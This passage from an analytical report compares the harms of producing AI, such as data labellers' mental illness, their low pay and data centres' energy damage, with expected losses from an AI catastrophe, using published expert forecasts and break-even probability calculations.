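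Many workers fall between these cases. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) found that someone whose title is customer service representative may do annotation, moderation and customer support under one contract. Payroll records don't show how many hours went to each task.

The evidence on labellers who don't moderate content is mostly testimony. Chukunzira, in *Digital chains, mental strains*, interviewed both labellers and moderators in Nairobi and found anxiety, burnout and trauma, which she links to graphic content, irregular income and isolation, but her interviews don't provide a rate. In the WageIndicator survey, six in ten respondents called their work mentally exhausting, but people can be exhausted without being traumatised or having a disorder. Applying the moderators' 55% to every labeller would almost certainly overstate the harm.

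### How many people label data

The most widely circulated figures for the number of data workers are much too high. *Versteckte Kosten von KI*, for instance, cites an estimate of 154 to 435 million "gig workers" when it introduces data workers. That range comes from the World Bank's *Working Without Borders* and covers everyone who finds paid work through online platforms, including logo designers, translators, architects and software developers.

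The two ends of the range come from different methods. For the lower end, the World Bank's researchers collected the number of registered workers on about 60% of the platforms they knew of and estimated the rest with a statistical model. The upper end is extrapolated from an online survey of 7,015 people in 17 countries, of whom 956 did online gig work. Gig work was a secondary or occasional job for two in three gig workers. The World Bank says no reliable sources exist for the size of this workforce.

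Counting only the people who do small tasks still doesn't show how many label data. The World Bank's *Can Poor, Vulnerable, and Low-Skilled Workers Also Access Digital Jobs?* puts the number of microworkers, who do tasks lasting seconds or minutes, at 156 million. This is 35.9% of the upper estimate of 435 million, and the same share of the lower estimate would be 55 million. Besides labelling images, microworkers fill in surveys, solve the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and like or repost companies' social media posts. They typically spend less than ten hours a week on all these tasks combined.

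Platforms' membership figures are no better. Clickworker has 4.5 million registered workers, but many people join a platform and do little, and others join several. One Venezuelan labeller told Rojas that she worked for five. Counts of platform accounts also leave out the staff of outsourcing firms. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* lists those firms' sizes, but it gives one firm more than three million employees, which can't be right.

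Narrower counts are far lower. Cunningham's *Teaching AI to think* (2026) reports a claim by Deel, an international payroll and hiring company, that more than 70,000 people worked as "AI trainers" at the end of 2025. The job title is new, and the count probably misses most labellers. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) estimates that nearly 200,000 people in the United States earned money from annotation in 2024, after adjusting for people who used several platforms. Scale AI, which published the study, has an interest in the industry looking large and beneficial.

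The size of the market offers a rough check. Rojas cites an estimate of $3.8 billion for data labelling worldwide in 2024. If all of that had gone to workers at the average of $3.30 an hour, it would have paid for about 1.15 billion hours of work, or 576,000 people working 2,000 hours a year. Labelling companies keep part of the money and some experts earn ten times the average, so the true number of full-time workers was probably lower. Estimates of the market's size are unreliable. Arends quotes one of $1.2 billion for the same year, and Oxford Economics puts the American market alone at $2.7 billion to $5 billion.

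A million labellers is therefore a reasonable round number for 2026, when the market is larger, if many of them work part-time. Nobody has counted them, and the true number could be several times higher or lower.

### Building a total

With a headcount, one can estimate the illness in disability-adjusted life years, or years of healthy life lost:

workers × share with a disorder × severity weight × years of illness.

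Suppose a million people label data, 25% of them develop a disorder because of the work, and the disorder has a severity weight of 0.2 and lasts five years. The loss is then 1,000,000 × 25% × 0.2 × 5 = 250,000 healthy life years.

None of these four inputs comes from measurements of AI labellers. The 25% is a guess, set at less than half the rate among the African moderators because many labellers never see violent material. The weight of 0.2 and the five years are also assumptions. The Kenyan medical reports support at least a year of symptoms after the job ends, but they concern some of the worst cases.

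| Case | Workers | Share with a disorder | Weight | Years | Healthy life years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200,000 | 10% | 0.1 | 2 | 4,000 |
| Illustration | 1,000,000 | 25% | 0.2 | 5 | 250,000 |
| High | 3,000,000 | 40% | 0.3 | 10 | 3,600,000 |

The high case is 900 times the low one, although no single input differs by more than a factor of 15. The inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, and they also depend on one another. A headcount of three million would have to include many people who label photographs for a few hours a week, and it is implausible that 40% of them would become ill from it.

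The estimate depends heavily on how many labellers handle disturbing material. If 100,000 of the million do and half of them become ill, along with 5% of the other 900,000, there are 95,000 cases instead of 250,000. With the same weight and duration, the loss falls to 95,000 healthy life years. Better data on how many labellers see such material would probably improve the estimate more than another survey of moderators.

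The share must also exclude people who would have become ill anyway. If a survey found disorders in 25% of labellers and in 10% of similar people in other jobs, only 15% of labellers would count, and the illustrative figure would fall to 150,000.

The 250,000 healthy life years are the eventual loss to one workforce, but the figures for energy damage are annual. Most of the moderators in the African survey had done the job for one to three years. If labellers stay for two years on average, half a million people start each year, and the annual loss is 125,000.

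The formula leaves out physical complaints such as back pain and failing eyesight, effects on workers' families, and deaths. One moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues that a Nigerian coworker had killed herself after permit problems kept her from going home, but a single report is not enough to estimate a rate.

### Would the workers be better off without the job?

Low pay is harder to include in such a total because the loss depends on what the worker would otherwise have earned. Someone who earns $2 an hour from labelling and could earn $1.50 elsewhere is 50 cents an hour better off than without the labelling job, so by that comparison the low wage counts as a gain.

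Some evidence suggests that many workers do gain. According to the World Bank, microworkers in poorer countries could earn more than their national minimum wage, and most want to continue. Its researchers surveyed workers through a paid task on a platform, so they didn't hear from people who had given up. AlgorithmWatch, a severe critic of the industry, also reports that Kenyan data workers want better treatment, not an end to the jobs. When Meta ended its contract with Sama in April 2026 and more than 1,000 people lost their work, the Data Labelers Association found many who could no longer afford to stay in Nairobi. But losing a job after years in it is worse than never having taken it, so their distress doesn't show that the job made them better off overall.

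Taking a job is good evidence of an expected benefit only if the worker knows what the job is. Moderators told Abdelkadir and colleagues that advertisements had mentioned customer service or translation, and one learned what the work was only on the first day of training. By the time they found out, many had moved to another country and couldn't easily afford to go back. A moderator who earned $2.20 an hour and left with severe PTSD is very probably worse off than if the job had never existed. Unpaid wages are also a loss. The Venezuelan labeller said one platform never paid her the $900 or so she was owed for three months' work.

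Workers who gain on balance may still have a complaint. Suppose an hour of labelling is worth $10 to a company, and the worker's next best option pays $1.50. Any wage between the two leaves both sides better off, by $8.50 in total. At $2, the worker gets 50 cents of that gain and the company gets $8. If the company can pay so little only because the worker is poor and has no better option, it is taking unfair advantage of her, which is what people usually mean by exploitation. She still gains from the job, but a fair employer would have paid her more.

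A government that sets a minimum rate risks sending the work elsewhere and leaving her with nothing, since clients can move labelling between countries quickly. This is the usual objection to higher pay, but it doesn't make $2 a fair wage. In this example, the company could pay $4 and still gain $6. Karya, an Indian platform, says it pays 20 times the minimum wage, which suggests that some buyers will accept much higher costs.

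If labelling amounts to 250,000 full-time jobs, workers lose $500 million a year for each dollar an hour that their pay falls below a fair wage. But their clients keep that money, so the loss cancels out in a sum that counts everyone's dollars equally. Whether any total can measure the wrong of exploitation is a separate question.

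## How large is the expected loss from an AI catastrophe?

In mid-2026, the median expert on a forecasting panel thought AI had a 2% to 10% chance of directly killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, depending on how fast the technology advances. Multiplying those probabilities by a tenth of the people now alive gives an expected loss of about 17 million to 83 million deaths. That is a minimum, because such a catastrophe could kill far more people. Other groups have given probabilities from about 0.1% to 25%, though mostly for different events. If the event is human extinction, also counting the people who would never be born can make the loss more than a hundred times larger.

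### The 2026 expert panel

The panel's figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute regularly questions a group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. This round ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The event they forecast was a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

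The institute asked for this probability under two assumptions about AI in 2030. Under slow progress, AI is at most a capable assistant to human workers. Under rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 with slow progress, and 1%, 5% and 10% with rapid progress. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because governments and societies have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

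An overall probability depends on how likely rapid progress is. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers an earlier round, gives a rough idea. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that outperforms top professionals in nearly all non-physical work, and a 25% chance that, if this happened, it would happen by 2039. That implies about a 20% chance by 2039. The rapid scenario should be less likely, because it comes nine years sooner and includes physical work. If the chance of rapid progress is 20% and progress is otherwise slow, the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. This estimate is rough, because progress could fall anywhere between the two scenarios and the medians of separate questions needn't match any one person's beliefs.

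The panel may also be underestimating the pace of AI progress. In the same round, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR, which measures this, had already estimated 3 hours and 6 minutes for one model before the round closed. If rapid progress is more likely than the experts thought, their conditional forecasts imply a higher overall risk.

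The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, again assuming rapid progress. AI would therefore account for about two-thirds of the risk of mass death this century.

### Surveys of safety leaders and AI researchers

People who work on existential risk give much higher figures. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent human disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%.

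The Centre for Effective Altruism ran the meeting and chose whom to invite, and most guests had presumably made the risk their work because they already thought it was high. The survey is therefore good evidence of what the field's leaders believe but a poor guide to informed opinion in general. The question also didn't mention AI, so the answers may include some risk from pandemics or nuclear war. Respondents disagreed about disempowerment too. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility but might not make the future bad.

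AI researchers as a whole are less pessimistic. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Each respondent got one of three similar questions about the chance of AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Depending on the wording, the median answer was 5% or 10%, and between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. Half of the respondents answered a version that set no deadline.

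All the respondents also answered a more general question about how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be, assuming that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median probability for an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was 5%. The mean was 9%, down from 14% in 2022.

In a December 2024 survey of researchers, the median chance given for extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less, and a quarter gave 25% or more. Hanania doesn't name the survey, but the date fits AI Impacts' fourth, which was done in 2024 according to the group's *FAQ* on its methods. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, also puts the median in AI Impacts' research at about 10%.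 In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he describes this as the chance that the technology "kills us all". His description is too strong if the question was like those in earlier surveys, because a respondent could give 10% while expecting most people to survive without any control over their future.

Two small polls from autumn 2026 found similar disagreement. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the risk at 60% to 80%, others called it low, and still others thought too little was known to give a number. Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10%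 chance of an AI catastrophe this century.

Headline figures are often one person's estimate. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

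### The 2022 tournament and the attempt to settle the dispute

The best earlier figures come from a tournament that ran from June to October 2022, which the institute describes in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Superforecasters and experts in several fields estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and could earn money by persuading one another. A catastrophe again meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The superforecasters' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13%, and the domain experts' was 12%.

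Forecasts of extinction due to AI, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, were much lower. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts, and 4.75% among fifteen specialists in existential risk in general.

The tournament and the 2026 panel used the same threshold and deadline for a catastrophe, so their figures can be compared. The tournament's superforecasters gave 2.13%, close to what the 2026 experts gave for slow progress, while the tournament's experts gave 12%, more than the 2026 experts gave even for rapid progress. The two groups of experts were different people, so the lower figures don't show that experts have become less worried. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters.

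In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from the two sides of this disagreement. The concerned group was 11 experts recommended by effective altruists, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse of civilisation) due to AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

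The two groups were much closer when the institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. The concerned group put the chance of more than 60% of humanity dying within a five-year period before 2100 at 32%, and the sceptics put it at 1%. On the wider question, which covered bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being, the concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The concerned group thought most of the danger would come before 2100, whereas the sceptics thought it was spread more evenly over the thousand years.

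| Who answered | When | Event | Deadline | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid |
| Summit attendees | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| AI researchers, from Hanania | December 2024 | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | Not stated | 10% |
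| AI researchers, from Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment due to AI | None in the main version | 5% or 10% |
| Concerned group | April–May 2023 | Extinction or collapse due to AI | 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical group | April–May 2023 | Extinction or collapse due to AI | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Domain experts | June–October 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 12% |
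| Superforecasters | June–October 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI experts | June–October 2022 | Extinction due to AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters | June–October 2022 | Extinction due to AI | 2100 | 0.38% |

### Why an average of these figures means nothing

The estimates in the last column answer different questions, so averaging them would not give the expert view. Suppose one forecaster believes that, by 2100, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, a 4% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity but not everyone, and a 6% chance of taking permanent control without killing many people. She would answer 1% to a question about extinction, 5% to the 2026 panel's question, and 7% to a question about extinction or disempowerment. Her answers are consistent, but their average of 4.3% is not her probability for any of the events she was asked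 about.

Experts give higher probabilities when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who rated 24 risks from AI in late 2025. For 18 of them, the experts saw a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changed. The 2026 panel gave at most 1% by the same year, but the two results are compatible because the study of 24 risks used a lower threshold. In that study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, and a cyberattack could do that much financial damage without killing anybody.

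The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the public 35%. The median superforecaster gave 70%, so superforecasters do not give low probabilities to every question about AI.

### Turning a century into a decade

The damage from data centres comes in yearly figures, so comparing it with a catastrophe requires a probability for a similar period. If the risk is the same in every decade, a probability p over n decades corresponds to a risk per decade of

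r = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n).

From mid-2026 to the end of 2100 is about 7.45 decades. The panel's 10% for rapid progress therefore becomes 1.4% per decade (1 − 0.9^(1/7.45)), or about 0.14% a year. Dividing 10% by 7.45 gives 1.3%, which is close enough when probabilities are low.

Converting estimates to a risk per decade makes figures with different deadlines comparable. The summit's median of 25% by 2100 is equivalent to 3.8% per decade. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for the next ten years is more than twice as high, even though it covers extinction alone.

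The assumption of constant risk is the weak point, and the panel's probabilities for three dates provide a way to check it. With rapid progress, the medians imply a risk per decade of about 2.2% until 2030, 2.0% between 2030 and 2050, and 1.1% after that. With slow progress, the rates are about 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.2%. The risk for the next few years is therefore about 0.2% a year if progress is rapid and 0.02% a year if it is slow. The average over the century would understate the near-term risk in the rapid case and overstate it in the slow one.

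### Counting deaths

Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* gives the world population as 8.3 billion. A 1% chance of extinction therefore means 83 million expected deaths, and a 1% chance of losing exactly a tenth of humanity means 8.3 million.

The event in the panel's question could be either of these or anything in between. The 2022 tournament offers a rough way to narrow it down, because the superforecasters' probability of extinction was 18% of their probability of catastrophe. If 18% of catastrophes kill everyone and the rest kill exactly a tenth of humanity, the average death toll is about 2.2 billion. A 1% chance of catastrophe then means 22 million expected deaths, and the panel's 2% to 10% means between 43 million and 220 million. These figures are probably too low even if the panel's probabilities are right, since a catastrophe that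 spares some people could still kill half of humanity.

The same calculation doesn't work for surveys that include disempowerment. Multiplying the summit's 25% by 8.3 billion people gives about 2 billion expected deaths, but the respondents didn't forecast that, because some of their 25% is for futures in which AI has taken control and most people are still alive. If only deaths count, the loss in those futures may be zero, which few of the respondents would accept.

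The expected loss also depends on whose deaths are counted. Most of today's adults will be dead by 2090 whatever happens, so a catastrophe in that year would mostly kill people who haven't been born yet. Counting only people now alive would give it little weight, which seems hard to defend because a child born in 2060 would lose as much by dying at 30 as anybody does today. Governments already count such people when they price carbon. Using today's population in place of the future population is simpler, and probably gives a slight underestimate because the world's population is still growing.

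### Life years and money

Counting deaths gives a victim aged 5 the same weight as one aged 85, while counting life years gives more weight to the young. If the average victim would otherwise have lived another 40 years, a 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 3.3 billion life years. The choice of measure matters more for causes of death that mainly affect the old, such as air pollution, than for an event that kills people of every age. In principle, life years could also cover disempowerment, by applying a severity weight to years lived under the control of machines, but nobody has a sound basis for choosing that weight.

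If each death is valued at the US figure of $10 million, a 1% chance of extinction is an expected loss of $830 trillion, about seven times the world's annual economic output. The valuation method is built on very small risks and is harder to justify for one this large. At the same rate, each person would pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk of death, but most people in the world don't have $100,000.

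The $10 million figure also reflects American incomes. With an illustrative world average of $1.5 million, the loss falls to about $125 trillion. But that average values a Kenyan's life below an American's because the Kenyan can pay less for safety, which many people find offensive in a calculation about the end of humanity. A comparison can use either value, as long as it uses the same one for people killed by a catastrophe and people killed by the harms of producing AI.

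Discounting can lower the figure further. At 2% a year, a loss in 2080 counts for about a third as much as the same loss today. Many economists discount future money because people will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. That reason doesn't easily apply to deaths, since a death in 2080 is no smaller a loss to the person who dies.

### People who would never exist

Extinction would also prevent all future people from existing. Their number depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. If 100 million people were born each year, somewhat fewer than now, for another 10,000 years, that would be a trillion people, and a 1% chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of 10 billion lives. A longer future would make the loss larger, with no obvious limit. Philosophers disagree about whether failing to exist is a loss at all. Someone who thinks it isn't can leave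 these people out and still count the 83 million expected deaths.

| What counts, at a 1% probability | A tenth of humanity dies | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 8.3 million | 83 million |
| Life years, at 40 per death | 330 million | 3.3 billion |
| Money, at $10 million per death | $83 trillion | $830 trillion |
| Deaths plus a trillion future lives | 8.3 million | About 10 billion |

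The bottom row assumes that humanity recovers if nine-tenths of it survives, so the number of people who live later is unchanged. By the other measures, extinction is ten times as bad as losing a tenth of humanity, but counting future lives makes it about 1,200 times as bad. Someone who counts future lives should therefore care much less about the 2026 panel's overall probability of catastrophe than about the portion that comes from extinction.

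## What does the comparison give when both sides are put in the same units?

If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the United States over the next ten years, the expected loss is about $34 trillion. That is roughly 900 times the damage from AI's electricity use there, which would be about $37 billion over the same period if use stayed at its 2025 level. The two amounts would be equal if the chance of catastrophe were about 0.001% a decade. No published study seems to make this comparison, so the arithmetic that follows is original, but its inputs are the published figures and rough totals given above.

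### The base case

About 340 million people live in the US. If all of them died, the loss at $10 million per death would be $3,400 trillion. A 1% chance of that is an expected loss of $34 trillion.

The 1% is a round number, but it is close to some published estimates. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, puts the risk from AI at 10% over a century, or 1.05% a decade if the risk is constant. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, uses his figure together with others for nuclear war and pandemics. It is the closest precedent for this calculation because it counts only American lives and values them as US agencies already do. But it compares the risk with the cost of reducing it and does not include the harms of producing AI.

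For the harms of producing AI, the base case uses Muller's provisional figure of $3.7 billion a year for AI's share of the damage from US data centres. That is $37 billion over ten years, and the $34 trillion on the catastrophe side is about 920 times as large. If all the damage from those data centres were attributed to AI, the ten-year total would be $246 billion and the ratio about 140.

The ratio of 900 is only as reliable as the 1% estimate it uses. If the probability of catastrophe were 0.01% a decade, the ratio would be 9. At 0.0001%, production harms would exceed the expected harm from catastrophe by a factor of 11.

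### The break-even probability

The *break-even probability* is the probability at which the two sides are equal:

break-even probability = production harms ÷ loss if the catastrophe happens.

For AI's share, the break-even probability is $37 billion ÷ $3.4 quadrillion, or 0.0011% a decade, about one in 92,000. Counting deaths gives the same result. At $10 million per death, $37 billion is equivalent to 3,700 deaths over the decade, which is 0.0011% of 340 million. For all data centres, the break-even probability is 0.0072%, about one in 14,000.

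Shulman and Thornley cite an average of about 41,000 road deaths a year in the US, which means an American has about a 0.12% chance of dying on the road in the next ten years. That is more than 100 times the break-even probability for AI's share.

The break-even figure is more useful than the ratio because it doesn't depend on a precise estimate of the risk. Someone who thinks the probability is between 0.1% and 20% a decade can't give a precise ratio, but can still tell which side is larger. Shulman and Thornley make the same point about their own calculation, for which it is often enough to know that a risk exceeds some low value. The figure also keeps the judgement about catastrophe separate from the damage from data centres, which researchers can at least estimate from records.

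Physicists discussed thresholds of this kind earlier. Before a particle collider started work at Brookhaven in the US, one group of physicists argued that its chance of destroying the Earth was below 2 in 100 million. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected that with 6 billion people alive, this limit still allowed 120 expected deaths. He argued that, to be consistent with how regulators treat radiation, an experiment should go ahead only if the chance of catastrophe is at most about one in a million billion per year, even without counting future generations.

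In the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner who wants the best for society would accept a single, immediate risk of extinction from very powerful AI only if that risk were below 0.28%. This threshold is about 250 times the break-even probability for production harms, because the model weighs extinction against AI's benefits. The comparison here leaves those benefits out. If economists' hopes are right, they would outweigh the production harms too. Muller calculates that if AI raised US output by 0.5%, the damage from its electricity would be 2.4% of the gain. The break-even probability of 0.0011% therefore only marks the point where the expected harm from catastrophe equals the harm from production. It doesn't show what level of risk is safe, or at what level AI is worth building.

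### If production harms grow

AI's electricity use is unlikely to stay at its 2025 level. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) expected AI to use 7% of US electricity by 2030. That would be roughly eight times its 2025 share, which was a little over 0.8% by Muller's figures.

The table shows whether growth changes the result. Its last column uses the sceptical group's median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, a 0.12% risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. That is about 0.016% a decade if the risk is the same in every decade. The column counts an existential catastrophe as the death of everyone.

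| Production harms | Over ten years | Break-even probability per decade | Larger side at 1% a decade | Larger side at the sceptics' 0.016% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share at its 2025 level | $37 billion | 0.0011% | Catastrophe, 900 times | Catastrophe, 15 times |
| All data centres at their 2025 level | $246 billion | 0.0072% | Catastrophe, 140 times | Catastrophe, 2 times |
| AI's share, ten times larger | $370 billion | 0.011% | Catastrophe, 90 times | Catastrophe, 1.5 times |
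| AI's share, a hundred times larger | $3.7 trillion | 0.11% | Catastrophe, 9 times | Production harms, 7 times |

On the sceptics' estimate of the risk, the expected harm from catastrophe is larger until the damage from producing AI reaches about 15 times its 2025 level. If the risk is 1% a decade, the expected harm from catastrophe is larger in every case in the table.

The tenfold row is realistic, given the forecast of an eightfold increase, though a cleaner grid would limit the damage. Reaching the hundredfold row through electricity alone is unrealistic, because AI would need about 3,800 terawatt-hours a year, at least three-quarters of what the whole country now generates.

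The risk of catastrophe may also grow as production harms grow. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel put the probability of catastrophe by 2100 five times higher if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results of the institute's 2022 tournament with it, reports that the superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, and at 1% if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. If data centres multiply because AI is becoming much more capable, the break-even probability rises, but so does the probability of catastrophe. Data centres could also multiply because many more people use ordinary chatbots, which would increase the damage without changing the risk much.

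### What the sceptics' number leaves out

The 0.12% is the median of the sceptics' answers, which ranged from 0.0001% to 2% according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues). Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the lowest answer is about an eightieth of the break-even probability for AI's share in 2025, and the highest is about 240 times that probability. The person who gave the lowest answer should therefore think that production harms are already larger than the expected harm from catastrophe.

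The number also covers only the worst outcomes. In this project, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, world output stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below a million. A disaster that killed 7 billion people would not count if the survivors rebuilt, but it would be far worse than any production harm.

Rosenberg and colleagues also report that the sceptics put the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity by 2100 at 1%, an estimate that covers some of these disasters. Even if each such event killed only 60%, the expected deaths would equal those from a 0.6% chance of everyone dying, or about 0.08% a decade. That is five times the figure in the table, so people who are sceptical about extinction can still expect a large loss from catastrophes that fall short of it. With this higher figure, the sceptics' ranking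 would reverse only when AI's damage reached about 70 times its 2025 level.

### When the risk falls

Spreading the risk evenly over the century probably overstates it for the next few years, at least in the sceptics' view. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450.

The 2022 tournament allows a more direct test because its forecasters gave probabilities for three dates. The superforecasters' median for extinction due to AI was 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. These figures imply the following rates:

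| Period | Extinction risk per decade | Compared with the 0.0011% break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2030 | About 0.0001% | A ninth |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.015% | 14 times |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.07% | 64 times |

If we accept these forecasts and count only extinction, production harms are larger than the expected harm from catastrophe until the end of 2030, and smaller after that. Over the ten years from late 2026, the risk of extinction is about 0.008% if it is constant between 2031 and 2050. That is about eight times the break-even probability, so an eightfold rise in production harms would make the two sides roughly equal.

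Counting smaller catastrophes narrows the gap for the period before 2030. The same superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by then. If such a catastrophe killed just a tenth, the expected deaths would be almost exactly at the break-even level. The experts on the 2026 panel gave the same event a 0.08% chance by 2030 even with slow progress, and 1% with rapid progress. At the same minimum death toll, the expected harm from catastrophe is about 16 times the production harms at their 2025 level with slow progress, and about 200 times with rapid progress.

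A short horizon therefore matters a good deal to a sceptic and very little to anyone who shares the panel's view. It is also unfair to the catastrophe side, because the carbon price includes all the future damage from a tonne emitted this decade, most of which comes many years later, whereas the risk figure includes only catastrophes that happen within the decade. If systems built before 2036 make a catastrophe in 2050 more likely, that extra risk should count too, but the base case omits it.

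### Data workers, in years of life

None of the dollar figures so far includes the people who label data. Their illness is easier to compare in years of healthy life, because a year counts the same in Nairobi as in New York.

The illustrative estimate for a workforce of a million was 250,000 healthy life years lost. On the catastrophe side, 8.3 billion people with an average of 40 years left have a total of about 332 billion years of life to lose. The 40-year average is a reasonable assumption, since Shulman and Thornley calculate that Americans would have about 14.6 billion years of life to lose in a catastrophe in the early 2030s, a little over 40 years each.

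Dividing the loss to workers by the loss in a catastrophe gives a break-even probability of about 0.00008%. This counts only one workforce, but companies would employ several over ten years. If labellers stay for two years, they lose 125,000 years of healthy life annually, or 1.25 million over a decade, which raises the break-even probability to about 0.0004% a decade. With the same turnover, the low case in the earlier estimate gives 0.000006% and the high case 0.005%. The high case was already implausible, so data work at its present scale seems unlikely to raise the threshold much above that.

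The harms can be added together once these years are given a price. At $10 million for 40 years of life, one year is worth $250,000, and the labellers' annual loss comes to about $31 billion. That is more than the top estimate for AI's energy damage worldwide, $22 billion. Illness among data workers may be the largest production harm, although its estimate, unlike the one for energy, is mostly guesswork.

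Taking the upper figure for everything gives a deliberately generous total for the world:

- $22 billion a year for energy
- $4.5 billion for the carbon emitted in making the equipment
- $8 billion for water, at $10 per cubic metre
- $31 billion for data workers' illness
- $5 billion for unfair pay, if 250,000 full-time workers are each $10 an hour short and the clients' savings count for nothing

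This comes to about $71 billion a year, or $710 billion over a decade. The deaths of 8.3 billion people, valued at $10 million each, would be a loss of $83 quadrillion, so the break-even probability is about 0.0009%. That is slightly below the base case, even though this estimate counts far more harm from producing AI, because the catastrophe side now includes everyone in the world.

### Where the two sides don't match

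The base case has several inconsistencies like this, and they don't all favour the same side. The table gives the break-even probability for AI's energy damage after changing one choice at a time, except in one row, which changes several related choices together.

| Change to the base case | Break-even probability per decade | Side that the base case had favoured |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0011% | |
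| Count only harm to Americans | 0.0003% | Production harms |
| Count the world, at $10 million a life | 0.0001% to 0.0003% | Production harms |
| Count the world, at $1.5 million a life | 0.0006% to 0.0018% | Unclear |
| Allow for ten fewer years of life to lose | 0.0015% | Catastrophe |
| $7 million a life, 7% discounting, all deaths in year ten | 0.003% | Catastrophe |
| $50,000 a life | 0.2% | Catastrophe |

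The clearest mismatch is that the base case counts only American deaths in a catastrophe but also counts harm to foreigners from data centres. Carbon makes up about 80% of the data centres' damage, and the carbon price Muller uses includes harm to people abroad. Counting only Americans on both sides means keeping the air pollution damage and only the American share of the climate damage. If that share is 15%, an illustrative figure, the damage falls to about $1.1 billion a year and the threshold to 0.0003%. Counting everyone on both sides has a similar effect.

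A worldwide calculation raises the question of whether to value all lives equally. Using a world average of $1.5 million per life instead of $10 million cuts the catastrophe side by 85%. It cuts production harms by much less, because most of their total comes from the price of carbon, which the row leaves unchanged. To the extent that the carbon price includes deaths in poor countries, it should change too. Valuing lives by national income therefore makes production harms look larger relative to catastrophe, unless the same values are used in the carbon price.

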